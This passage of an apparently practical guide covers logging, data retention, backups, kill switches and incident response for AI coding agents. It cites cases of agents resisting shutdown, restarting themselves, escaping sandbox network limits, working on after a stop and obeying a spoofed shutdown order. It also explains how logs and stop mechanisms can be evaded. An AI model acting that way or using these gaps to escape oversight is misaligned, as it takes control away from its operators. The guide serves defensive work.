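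The user can set the retention period as low as one day or tell Claude Code not to write transcripts at all. A purge command also deletes a project's transcripts and matching lines of the prompt history, but not the session's folder of temporary files. Memory snapshots taken to diagnose a fault contain the full conversation and every credential the process held, and Anthropic says that neither the purge nor the scheduled deletion removes them.

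### Encryption with a key that someone can destroy

Deleting a record from old backups is slow, and sometimes a lock prevents it. Operators can instead use encryption, a method called cryptographic erasure. The logging program creates a new key, say for each day, and encrypts that day's records before storing them. The keys go into a separate key store, and backups copy only the encrypted records. When the 30 days are over, the operator destroys that day's key, and every copy of the records becomes unreadable at once, including those in backups with 90 days still to run.

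Destroying an encryption key erases the data only if no copy of the key survives. If the company keeps backups of the key store for 90 days, the key also survives for 120 days, and the encryption hasn't helped. Destroying the key also doesn't remove text that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere, or the terminal output and the provider's copy, which existed before the encryption. Using one key per session instead of one per day makes it easier to erase a single leak and keep the rest. If someone destroys a key by mistake, the evidence encrypted with it is lost.

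Customers usually can't erase a provider's records by destroying encryption keys. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* states that the company doesn't encrypt its abuse-monitoring logs with the customer's own keys, so destroying those keys leaves the logs readable. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a planned alternative in which OpenAI stores the content but only the customer controls the keys. Destroying the keys should then make the content unreadable, though OpenAI presents the arrangement as a way to keep its staff from reading the content and doesn't discuss erasure.

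### What the model providers keep

Providers keep conversations mainly to detect abuse, and their terms changed repeatedly in 2026. The table lists the terms for developers and companies that use the models through an API.

| Service | Usual retention | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for content that breaks the usage policy; 5 years for feedback |
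| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for abuse logs; at least 30 days for responses stored by default | Until the customer deletes them, for some stored conversations and agents |
| Gemini API (Google) | 55 days | As law or regulation requires |
| Google Cloud, other makers' "Advanced AI" models | Up to 30 days for all prompts and responses | Not stated |

Anthropic's documents differ slightly on the first row. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says that data is automatically deleted within 30 days. The newer page on API retention says that Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos series, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Planning for 30 days is safest unless a contract specifies less.

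Google logs Gemini API prompts, any context sent with them and the model's output, according to its *Abuse monitoring*. It has done this for paying customers since December 2024, as Willison noted in *Preview*. For most of its own models on Google Cloud, Google keeps only prompts that its classifiers flag as suspicious, for up to 90 days. It exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement by default.

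Under zero data retention, the provider stores no prompts or responses after it has answered. OpenAI requires prior approval for this, and some of its services that store conversations for the customer are not eligible. Even under zero retention, Anthropic may keep a session for up to two years if its safety systems flag it, and OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse. An agent that starts searching for credentials is presumably more likely than most to trigger a flag, so the provider may keep its sessions longest, even though those are the ones an operator would most want deleted.

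Anthropic requires data retention for its most capable models and keeps the data longer if a safety investigation or the law requires it. AWS makes certain models available only to customers who allow it to retain their data and share it with the model's maker. In September 2026, Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic was giving way to complaints from large customers and would eventually offer them zero-retention protections. Anthropic's API page, which covers later models, still requires 30 days of retention unless the company expressly authorises an exception.

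### Why the password has to change anyway

The developer can delete the transcript, and an administrator can clean the central store, but neither can show that nobody read the password first. The developer also can't remove it from the provider's logs, so an exposed credential needs replacing even if every log she can reach is clean. She creates a new password, switches the shop to it, disables the old one and checks that a login with the old one fails. The copies that remain in backups for the next 120 days can then no longer be used to log in.

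She should repair the error message before the switch, or the next run of the test will print the new password.

Changing passwords doesn't make a customer's address or a medical record any less sensitive, and replacing an encryption key doesn't protect files that someone copied while the old key still opened them. Short retention and deletion matter much more for this kind of information.

### Recording little and recording enough

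These controls all lead to short, sparse records, but anyone investigating an agent's actions will want fuller ones. OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet* advises logging neither too much nor too little, depending on the purpose. That advice is sound, but the operator still has the hard task of deciding how much to log.

Government guidance leans towards keeping more logs. The main document is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection*, developed with counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada, New Zealand, Japan and elsewhere. It covers an approved logging policy, the quality of entries, retention, central collection and secure storage. Blumira, a security company, reports in its summary of the guidance that default retention periods are often too short and that discovering an incident can take up to 18 months. In April 2026, the Australian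 Signals Directorate (2026) warned that missing logs give attackers an advantage.

A transcript kept for 30 days would be deleted long before an 18-month delay ended. But keeping full transcripts for 18 months would create a large collection of source code and stray passwords. Users have faced the same conflict on a smaller scale. In July 2026, dev.ua reported complaints from Claude Code users whose old conversations had disappeared. Anthropic replied that keeping transcripts on disk indefinitely carries real security and privacy risks because they can contain credentials.

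A workable compromise is to keep two records. The detailed record holds the commands, their output and the model's text. Few people can read it, and it expires after perhaps 30 days. The action log holds one short entry per action, and the company might keep it for two years. An entry for the failing test could give the time, session number, account, program (`npm`), result ("failed"), number of files changed and hosts contacted. Both records use the same session number, so an investigator who notices an odd entry in the log can find the detail while it exists. Somebody needs the authority to suspend deletion of the detailed record if suspicion arises in time.

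OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, has drafted conventions that fit this arrangement. They record each operation, such as a call to a model or a tool, as a span. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software not record instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. Users can opt in to recording them on the span, which the project considers suitable for systems not yet in production. For production systems with sensitive data, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and keeping only a reference on the span. *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* adds an optional event that can store inputs and outputs independently of spans.

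The conventions also let operators redact messages. The software can pass messages to a function that the operator supplies, and if it also records their content on the span, it should do so only after that function has made any changes.

For an agent with a shell, however, the defaults record too little. A tool span would normally show the tool's name, the call number and any error, while the arguments and result are opt-in. Every command would appear as another use of the same shell tool, whether it listed a folder or deleted a database. The operator has to add at least the program's name and what it changed. Some telemetry systems also keep only a sample of spans to save money. That is fine for measuring speed but not for an action log, because the sample could leave out a deletion. The conventions are still in development, so field names may change.

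### Putting the records beyond the agent's reach

A transcript in the developer's home folder is weak evidence, because an agent running under her account could edit or delete it. The agent might do this without intending to hide anything, for example by removing a folder of old logs to free disk space.

The harness should therefore send both records out of the agent's environment as soon as it creates them. It can send each entry to another machine using a credential that permits adding entries but not reading, changing or removing them. Someone who stole this credential could add false entries but not erase true ones. Logs from the broker and the network proxy are more dependable still, because both programs run outside the agent's environment and the agent can't switch them off.

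Operators can also use a hash chain to detect changes to the log. Each entry *eᵢ* is stored with a hash of the entry and the previous hash, *hᵢ* = H(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*). If someone alters entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and correcting it means recomputing every later hash. Someone with full control of the log could recompute them, or delete the last 20 entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid, so the operator regularly copies the latest hash to a system the agent can't write to. Checking the log against that copy reveals both kinds of tampering but can't restore lost data.

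None of this helps with an action that was never logged. If the harness crashes or something stops it from sending entries, the central store receives nothing. Numbering the entries lets operators spot missing ones, and if the harness also sends a regular "still running" message, they can tell when it has stopped sending.

### Protecting the backups

A backup can preserve a secret for too long, but it is also the operator's best protection against an agent that deletes the wrong database. Backups need the same protection from the agent as the live data, and often get less. (PocketOS's backups are a case in point, which belongs with the accident reports.)

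The backups should have their own credentials. If the cloud login on the developer's laptop can delete both the shop's database and its backups, one mistaken command or hijacked session can remove both. A separate account prevents this if its login isn't on any machine where an agent runs. The backups also need a separate location, because deleting a disk or closing an account may remove everything stored in it. A synchronised folder doesn't count as a backup, because it also copies deletions.

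Many storage services offer a deletion lock, which prevents a file from being deleted or overwritten before a set date. In the strictest versions, even an administrator can't lift it early. The lock should last longer than it might take to notice damage. If an agent corrupts the orders table and the company notices after 40 days, backups that go back only 30 days will all contain the corrupted table.

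Locking a backup also prevents an administrator from removing a leaked password from it. This is another reason to keep transcripts out of general backups, or to encrypt the transcripts with keys that the operator can destroy. The shop's locked backup should include its database but not the agent's transcripts.

Finally, someone has to test the restore. For the web shop, this means loading last night's backup on a separate machine, checking that yesterday's orders are there and noting how long the restore took. A restore also brings back old configuration files with passwords that the developer has since replaced, so the shop may fail to connect until someone enters the new ones.

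## Designing a kill switch that works

A kill switch limits the damage the developer later has to repair from backups. It has to work while the agent is still running commands, perhaps on several machines. Safety researchers call the goal interruptibility. People can pause, redirect or stop an interruptible agent at any point and reverse its actions where possible, and the agent can't tamper with the controls.

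### What a stop has to cover

Suppose the developer leaves the agent working for the evening. It has fixed the test, asked a second agent to review the change, and queued an e-mail to customers about new delivery times. At eleven she sees on her phone that orders are disappearing from the database. By then several things could still be acting on the agent's behalf.

| What may still act | At the web shop | What ends it |
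|---|---|---|
| New model calls | The harness sends the latest output to the model and gets another command back | The provider, or a gateway in front of it, refuses the agent's requests |
| Running processes and their children | A script that the agent's test program started | Halting the whole container or virtual machine |
| Scheduled and remote jobs | A nightly clean-up in the laptop's scheduler; a deployment at the cloud provider | Deleting the schedule entry; cancelling the job with the provider |
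| Other agents | The reviewing agent, perhaps on another machine | A separate stop for each agent |
| Queued actions | 500 e-mails waiting at the mail service | Freezing the queue at the mail service |
| Valid credentials | A cloud token that the agent obtained earlier | Revocation, expiry or refusal at the broker |

It is easy to believe that all of this has stopped when it hasn't. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) constructs a case in which the control software receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the task's token and detects that its process has ended. But a queue had already accepted a message from the task, and a worker on another machine can still act on it. The three observations were correct, but the confirmation showed only that a server had accepted the cancellation request, and the other two covered only one token and one process.

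*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found the same problem in real software. It tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks, and in every one an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. The usual cause was a tool running in a separate thread that the framework couldn't interrupt. The tests check whether this can happen, so they don't show how often it does. Khan expects the harm to be limited to the one action already under way.

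### Why closing the window leaves work running

When the developer closes the terminal window, the operating system sends a hang-up signal to the programs attached to that terminal. Most programs end when they receive it, but a program can ignore the signal, or run without a terminal, as Claude Code's background sessions do.

Killing the harness stops its requests to the model, unless something restarts it. On Linux and macOS, however, its child processes don't automatically end with it. The operating system assigns them a new parent and they keep running. If the agent had started a script that deletes old orders in batches, the script would keep deleting them.

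Stopping one part can start another. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a task that begins when a regular signal is lost. On the laptop, this might be a small script that the agent wrote to keep the test server available, which restarts both the server and the agent whenever they send no signal for a minute. The developer has to disable that script before she stops the agent, so she needs to know that it exists. The paper proposes that the shutdown software use records of everything the agent has started, and that both the records and the software stay where agents can't change them.

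### Why the switch must not rely on the agent

Typing "stop" into the conversation often stops an agent, and it is worth trying for an ordinary change of mind. It is a weak safeguard because, like an instruction not to open `.env`, it depends on the model obeying. The harness may not pass the message on until the current command has finished, and the model may then continue anyway, as some accident reports describe.

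In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Agents can also be hard to stop for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI writes that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they hit the limits of a sandbox, while a newer model built for long tasks often kept trying. *The Law of Stop* (2026) concludes that instructions and training alone can't reliably enforce anyone's authority to stop an agent.

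The switch should run outside the agent's environment, under an account the agent can't use, and work even if the harness has crashed or the model isn't responding. A button in the harness's window is convenient, but the operator also needs a way to stop the agent when that window freezes.

OpenAI took this approach with Control Room, a system it announced in November 2026 for its research work. Every research job gets an identification number. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each time a job requests output, the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Control Room denies permission if someone has stopped the job. OpenAI put the check in that software because researchers write and frequently change the code of their own jobs, but all the jobs get their model output from a few central programs.

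Control Room covers only the first row of the table, though. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the underlying process may continue after the stop, without further model output. A deletion script the model had already started could presumably run to the end.

### Building the switch in layers

Because no single control reaches every row of the table, a good switch triggers several. For the web shop they might be the following.

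1. **Refuse new requests.** The broker rejects everything from this agent, and the model gateway, if there is one, stops passing on its conversation. This takes a second or two and ends most of the agent's ability to act on other systems.
2. **Cut the network.** The agent's container or virtual machine loses its connection. Many firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the switch also has to close the ones already open.
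3. **Halt the container or virtual machine.** This reaches every process inside, including children that the developer has never heard of. Pausing the machine preserves its memory for an investigation, whereas switching it off discards it.
4. **Disable the identity and revoke its tokens.** Disabling the agent's account prevents it from getting new tokens. The operator also has to revoke those it already has, including any it passed to other agents.
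5. **Cancel queued and remote work.** This has to happen at the service that holds the work, such as the mail service or the cloud provider.
6. **Block restarts.** Supervisor programs, schedules and automatic start-up settings can all bring the agent back, so the switch turns them off.

The switch should first disable any task set to run when the agent goes silent, then start these steps at the same time where it can. One step can stop activity that another misses. For example, halting the container ends a local script but has no effect on a cloud deployment. Revoking the cloud token may block the deployment's next step, but it leaves the script running.

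Participants in a workshop held by NIST, the American standards agency, were also concerned that isolating a single machine may not contain an agent that can use several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

Zhu and Wang argue that the receiving service should also enforce the stop. In their tests, an action scheduled earlier still went through in the three runs that sent only a cancellation or withdrew the authority only at its source. It failed in both runs that also blocked the old authority at the receiving service. These are very few runs, and none used real outside services, but the reasoning seems right. A mail service, for example, is the last place where anyone can stop an e-mail, so a block there works whichever machine sent the request.

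A separate identity for each agent makes the fourth step much easier. If an agent works under a developer's own account, disabling that account locks her out during an emergency. If five agents share a key, revoking it stops all five. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends giving each agent its own key, which the operator can revoke on the issuing provider's platform.

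Some of the changes an agent makes remain after it is stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* mentions saved instructions, shared memory and changed configuration files, all of which can affect other programs later. If the agent wrote "delete orders older than a week" into its memory files, the next session might continue deleting orders.

### Tokens that work until they expire

How quickly revoking a token takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens. Some services check the token with the issuer on every request, so the first request after revocation fails.

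Other services check only the token's digital signature and expiry date. This is faster and works even when the issuer is offline, but it cannot detect that a token has been revoked. A 15-minute token may therefore keep working for up to 15 minutes after the operator disables the agent's account. Some services query the issuer but reuse the result for a few minutes, which can also delay revocation. Likewise, removing an SSH key from a server prevents new logins, but a session that is already open normally continues until someone closes it.

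An agent may also exchange its credential for a narrower one and give that to a second agent, which can keep using it after the original is revoked. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those held by agents further down the chain. The paper also describes OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, which issues new credentials when a sandbox restarts and invalidates the old ones. This protects against someone who copied a credential before the restart, but it doesn't by itself invalidate tokens issued by outside services.

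Operators who routinely revoke credentials have fewer to revoke in an emergency. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists events that should trigger revocation, including the end of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of model and an abnormal pattern of requests. If the agent's upload token had been revoked once the test was fixed, the developer would have one fewer credential to find at eleven o'clock.

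### Permission that lapses unless someone renews it

Most kill switches depend on a command reaching its destination, which can fail when the switch is needed. In a heartbeat design, the agent's permission lasts only a short time, and a controller outside the agent's environment keeps renewing it. To stop the agent, the controller stops renewing it. The permission also expires if the controller crashes or loses its connection.

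If each permission lasts for time *L* and is renewed every *h*, the stop can come up to *h* after the last renewal, so access ends between *L* − *h* and *L* after the stop. For example, if permissions last 60 seconds and are renewed every 20 seconds, the agent loses access 40 to 60 seconds after the stop.

A shorter permission stops the agent faster but causes more accidental stops. If one renewal in 100 fails at random, then with the figures above, three renewals in a row would fail and the permission would lapse about once in 230 days. If the permission lasted only 20 seconds, with the same interval between renewals, every failed renewal would stop the agent, about once every 33 minutes. Real network faults come in bursts, so accidental stops with the longer permission would happen more often than once in 230 days.

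If the Control Room service is unavailable, the model software refuses all requests from the research jobs the service covers. With this design, a fault in the controller will stop every agent. That seems acceptable for coding agents, whose work can usually wait an hour, but much less so for an agent that answers urgent calls.

Heartbeats fail if the agent can renew its own permission. If a program renews it automatically whatever the agent is doing, they protect only against the loss of the controller. Renewal should depend on a check, such as a working monitor or a person who confirms every few hours that the agent should continue. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* cites a simpler version from Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, who recommends time-limited credentials so that agents don't "operate in perpetuity".

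In a weaker kind of heartbeat, a running task checks in regularly and is told in reply whether it has been cancelled. Khan tried this with Temporal, a system for running long jobs. A task that sent heartbeats stopped when it was cancelled, while the same task without them still completed its action after being cancelled. This is useful for well-written tasks, but it depends on the task's own code.

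### How long a stop takes

If the layers start together, the slowest one determines when the agent has really stopped:

*time to stop* = *detection* + *decision* + max(*halting processes*, *ending credentials*, *cancelling work*)

Suppose a monitor detects the missing orders after 60 seconds, and the developer takes another 300 seconds to read the alert and decide to stop the agent. The container halts almost at once, but the agent has already given a copy of its cloud token to a program running elsewhere, and nobody can revoke the token before it expires 900 seconds later. That program therefore has access until 21 minutes after the orders went missing. If the token had stayed with a broker that can cut off access in 2 seconds, access would have ended after about 6 minutes.

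| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Slowest layer | Total | Actions at one every 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token valid until it expires | 60 s | 300 s | 900 s | 21 min | 252 |
| Broker cuts access | 60 s | 300 s | 2 s | about 6 min | 72 |
| Broker, with the monitor allowed to stop the agent | 60 s | 0 s | 2 s | about 1 min | 12 |

The last two rows assume that the other layers also finish within 2 seconds. If freezing the e-mail queue requires a ten-minute call to the mail service's support desk, that step becomes the slowest layer, and the time in the second row rises from about 6 minutes to 16.

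With the broker in place, the decision accounts for 300 of the 362 seconds, so a faster switch would hardly help. OpenAI had a much longer delay of this kind in September 2026, when a research agent got around its sandbox's internet restrictions. The alert arrived within 15 minutes, according to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*. A person acknowledged it, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours, until someone shut it down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, which led to confusion about whether it should have been stopped.

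OpenAI says Control Room stops a job within 35 seconds. The count starts when the system receives the order, so it covers only the last part of the total time needed to stop a job. The delay comes from stored answers that the model software reuses to handle the volume of requests. Clubic notes that no independent body has published an evaluation of the system.

A firm rule can shorten the decision. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI's responders must pause the activity unless they identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. If detection takes 15 minutes and the switch takes 35 seconds, the worst case would be about 46 minutes. Clubic adds that in sufficiently serious cases, OpenAI lets its monitoring model stop a run without waiting for a person.

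An automatic stop doesn't wait for a person to decide, but it will sometimes interrupt good work. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the agent can do during the wait. If the agent can reach only a test database, waiting five minutes for a person does little harm. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from the NIST workshop that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, which is a good reason to let the monitor act first when an agent has access to live data.

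### Actions that are over before anyone can stop them

Even the one-minute arrangement cannot stop a deletion that takes a second. PocketOS lost its data in nine seconds. For actions like this, the operator has to delay the action or make it reversible.

In a delayed design, the service accepts a deletion request but waits before carrying it out. The delay has to be longer than the time it takes to stop the agent. If stopping it takes six minutes in total, the operator might choose a half-hour delay to allow for slower responses at night. The service should notify a person as soon as the request arrives, since otherwise nobody will know to intervene during the delay. It should also tell the agent clearly that the deletion is scheduled, because an agent that finds the data still there might conclude that the command failed and look for another way to delete it.

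With an undo period, deleted data disappears from view at once, but the service keeps it for, say, seven days before erasing it. As with a deletion lock on backups, the period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the damage, so seven days may be too short.

Neither design works if the agent's credentials allow it to shorten the delay or empty the recycle bin. The operator should check this in the service's documentation and then test it, because some services offer immediate erasure as an option on the same command.

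An e-mail or a bank transfer usually can't be undone once it is sent, so only a delay or a person's approval beforehand will help. When deletions are delayed, though, the data continues to take up storage, and a customer who has asked the shop to erase her address may have to wait. Staff will also want a way around the delay when a disk is full. A separate procedure for urgent deletions, using a login that no agent has, seems better than a shorter delay for everyone.

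### Stopping at once or under control

Factories have faced a similar choice for decades, because cutting the power to a machine can leave a heavy part hanging. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | Machine | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts immediately | Freeze the virtual machine and refuse all requests |
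| 1 | Bring the machine to rest under control, then cut power | Start nothing new, allow the current step up to 30 seconds, then freeze everything |
| 2 | Bring the machine to rest but leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its access in place |

An emergency stop on a machine has to be category 0 or 1, meaning it cuts power either immediately or after a controlled stop. The same rule makes sense for agents, because a paused agent still has its credentials, and a fault or a careless click could restart it.

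An immediate stop can leave an operation half finished. Suppose the agent is moving 100,000 customer addresses from an old database table to a new one, and the shop has already switched to the new table. If the stop comes after 40,000, the shop can't find addresses in the new table for the other 60,000 customers. A database can prevent this by treating the move as one transaction, which it either completes or reverses. But a transaction usually covers only one system. If the agent charges a customer's card through a payment service and is stopped before it records the order in the shop's database, neither system will correct the mismatch.

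A controlled stop gives the agent time to finish its current step, but it also gives a hijacked agent another 30 seconds. According to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, the security company Check Point thinks the stop should be immediate and automatic when an outsider has taken over the agent. When the agent is only pursuing its task too eagerly, which the company considers far more common, Check Point prefers to block the dangerous step and offer a safe alternative, with the kill switch as a last resort. Check Point sells software that steers agents this way, and it bases its case on its own experiments. But it reasonably points out that users will look for ways around security tools that interrupt useful work too often.

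The operator often can't tell at first which case it is, so a mixed stop may be the best choice. The broker immediately refuses all new requests, so no data can leave and no further remote action can start through it, while local processes get ten seconds to finish writing their files. The controller must enforce this limit, and the agent must not be able to extend it.

Restarting is also risky because an agent may repeat an action it completed before the pause, as happened in two of the frameworks Khan tested. If that action was a payment, the customer pays twice. Many payment services accept a unique number with each request and ignore a second request with the same number, which prevents the double payment if the agent's software uses this feature.

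### Who may press the switch

*The Law of Stop* describes a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's told it to. An agent that obeys any message saying "shut down" lets outsiders disrupt the business, so the order to stop should arrive outside the conversation, through a login that the switch can verify.

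Anyone on duty with a verified login who sees something alarming should be able to press the switch without first finding a manager or proving that the agent is at fault. An unnecessary stop might waste an hour of the agent's work, but the shop might lose its orders if an employee hesitates. An unnecessary stop does more harm when the agent runs critical services, so the operator may want to require two people to agree, provided that both are available at night.

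The right to restart should be much narrower. On factory machines, releasing the emergency button must not start the machine again; somebody has to do that separately. Voluntary guidance that NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published in October 2026 has a comparable rule for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that operators should check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work before they restart the agents. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.)

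If the agent is part of software that the company rents, it may be unclear whether the company or the vendor can stop it. The contract should specify this and include a phone number that someone answers at night. A developer working alone needs only a way to stop the agent from a second device, since the problem may be on her laptop. The login she uses to stop the agent should not be stored on that laptop.

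### Running a stop drill

A kill switch that nobody has tested may not work, especially after someone adds a tool or moves a server. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer use any system. The article recommends including agents that work together in the drill, because tests of single agents can miss what a group can do. The October guidance also lists drills among its preparations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

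For the web shop, the drill should use a copy of the system with invented customers. It might go as follows.

1. The developer sets up harmless items that together cover every row of the table: an agent in the middle of a task, a child process, a scheduled job, a remote job, a second agent, a queued message and a valid token.
2. Each item that can run writes the time to a log outside the agent's environment every five seconds.
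3. A colleague who hasn't prepared the drill receives an alert, decides what to do and presses the switch.
4. The developer reads the last time that each item wrote. The latest of them shows when the activity really ended.
5. She tries the token from a different computer, looks for the message in the queue and waits until the scheduled job's next start time has passed.
6. She restarts the laptop and the container service to see whether anything comes back.

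*Safe AI Evaluation* recommends having an independent program or person check that the switch worked, instead of relying on the switch's own report. Zhu and Wang suggest recording one of three results: stopped, still active, or impossible to tell. The third matters because a remote service that doesn't respond may still be working, and recording it as stopped would hide the gap that the drill is supposed to find.

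A second drill can test what happens when the monitor fails. The Vanguard USA reports that, under the October guidance, shutdown policies should cover monitor outages and tampering as well as unintended actions by the agent. The developer could switch off the monitor during a harmless task and see whether the agent stops, keeps running unmonitored or triggers an alert.

The drill also measures the times used in the time-to-stop formula. If the colleague took 12 minutes to find the switch's login, the operator should make that login easier to find before buying faster software. A drill every few months, and after any change to the agent's tools or permissions, is probably enough for a small company.

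### Products sold as kill switches

Several companies began selling kill switches for agents in 2026. The descriptions below come from the vendors.

CrowdStrike, a security company, says its AI Kill Switch can end a running agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the corporate network. An authorised administrator triggers it, and the software records each action. DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* reports that the product currently stops agents at a gateway, and that CrowdStrike plans to add termination on the computer itself next. Until then, buyers should ask what happens to a script that is already running on a laptop.

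JetStream Security says its product revokes one agent's access without affecting other agents and that operators can reverse the stop, according to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*. Axios reports that Salesforce's MuleSoft can stop anything from a single request to a company's entire account. MuleSoft claims that its stop order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* lists other products, including one from Trust3 AI that can stop an agent automatically when its security score falls below a set level.

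Based on their descriptions, these products appear to cover the gateway, identity and restart layers well. The descriptions include little about child processes, jobs at outside services or messages already in a queue. None of the products comes with independent measurements of how long a complete stop takes, so a buyer should run the drill above during the trial period.

Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, raised a different objection in Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. He compared a kill switch to a brake, because the driver still has to know when to press it. He thinks the hard part is identifying the right agent in time to stop it, and proving afterwards what it did. Parnes has a commercial interest in the question, but the time-to-stop formula supports his point. With a two-second broker, detection and decision take 360 of the 362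 seconds, and a better switch can't shorten either.

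## What to do when an agent is suspected of unintended actions

At eleven in the evening, the developer gets an alert on her phone. The agent she left working on the failing test has opened the file that holds her cloud login, and a new access key has appeared in the company's cloud account. She can't tell yet whether anything is wrong, because the agent may have needed a cloud setting for the test and a colleague may have created the key.

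The response to a real problem follows roughly this order: check the signal, pause the agent, isolate its environment, preserve the evidence, replace exposed credentials, look for anything the agent left behind, reconstruct events, restore the damaged data, notify the people affected, and decide whether to resume. Some of these steps overlap, but others must happen in order. If the developer replaces a password while the agent is still running, the agent may pick up the new one. If she cleans up before copying the evidence, she may never find out what happened.

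### What the official guidance covers

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's current guidance on the subject (SP 800-61 Revision 3). It defines an incident as anything that endangers information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates security policies. Its examples all involve an attacker, but the definition doesn't require one, so an overeager agent that uses a login without permission has caused an incident, whatever its motive.

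The 2012 version described incident response as a separate cycle of activities, when most incidents were over within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months. Revision 3 lists results an organisation should achieve, such as containing the incident and checking backups before using them. It leaves out detailed instructions because they change too often and differ too much between organisations.

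The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), official guidance co-written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends developing and testing procedures to detect, contain and recover from the compromise of an agent, but it doesn't list the steps. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, agents also don't fit some assumptions behind ordinary incident response, including that software behaves the same way every time and that the evidence is in familiar places such as system logs.

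### Who takes charge

In a larger company, the security team handles break-ins, and an AI or safety team handles model behaviour. If an agent with a valid login deletes orders, each team may expect the other to act. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) notes that staff often detect such cases as ordinary security incidents, and only later analysis points to the AI.

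The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) gives a sample division of work. An incident commander is accountable for declaring the incident and taking the model offline, and an AI engineer carries out both. Legal staff are accountable for what the company tells outsiders. Companies can adapt the details, but one person should lead from the start, whatever the cause is.

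A sensible default is to treat every case as a security incident until someone knows the cause, with the AI team supplying expertise on the model. Security teams are more likely than AI teams to have someone on duty at night with the authority to disconnect a machine. At the web shop, the developer may have to lead, but a colleague should check her conclusions because she chose the agent's task and permissions.

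### Signals that deserve a check

| Signal | At the web shop | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reading credentials unrelated to the task | The agent repairing a test opens the cloud login | A search through a whole folder included the file |
| New accounts, keys or scheduled jobs | A new access key appears in the cloud account | A colleague created it |
| Unexpected network destinations | A command uploads data to a file-sharing site | A new package comes from an unfamiliar host |
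| Changes to logs | An hour of entries is missing | A routine clean-up removed them |
| Work continuing after a stop | Orders disappear after someone has pressed the switch | A queue is delivering requests it accepted earlier |

*What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, also warns about unexpected reads of environment variables and secret stores, and unexpected outbound connections. It is about programs that process datasets, but the reasoning also applies to a coding agent, which has a limited task too. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to record events such as new service accounts, widened permissions and unusual uploads.

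Changes to logs need attention even when the agent was following a request. In a hypothetical example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The directorate recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

Reading a credential file is probably the weakest signal in the table, because coding agents open many files. Work that continues after a stop is the most urgent, because it means containment has failed. Signals are stronger evidence when they fit together. For example, a colleague might well create an access key at 11 p.m., but it would be an odd coincidence if she did so three minutes after the agent opened the cloud login.

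Sometimes the first sign comes from outside the organisation. Another company may complain that the shop's server is attacking it, or a customer may ask where her order went. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to give outsiders a way to report such things and to take the reports seriously.

### When to pause

Let *p* be the probability that the problem is real, *L* the loss that a pause would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the pause. The developer should pause the agent when

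*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the operator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of a real problem, that pausing the agent now would avert a $200,000 loss if the problem is real, and that the pause would cost $1,000 in delayed work. The expected saving is 5 per cent of $200,000, or $10,000, so she should pause. With these figures, she should pause at any probability above 0.5 per cent.

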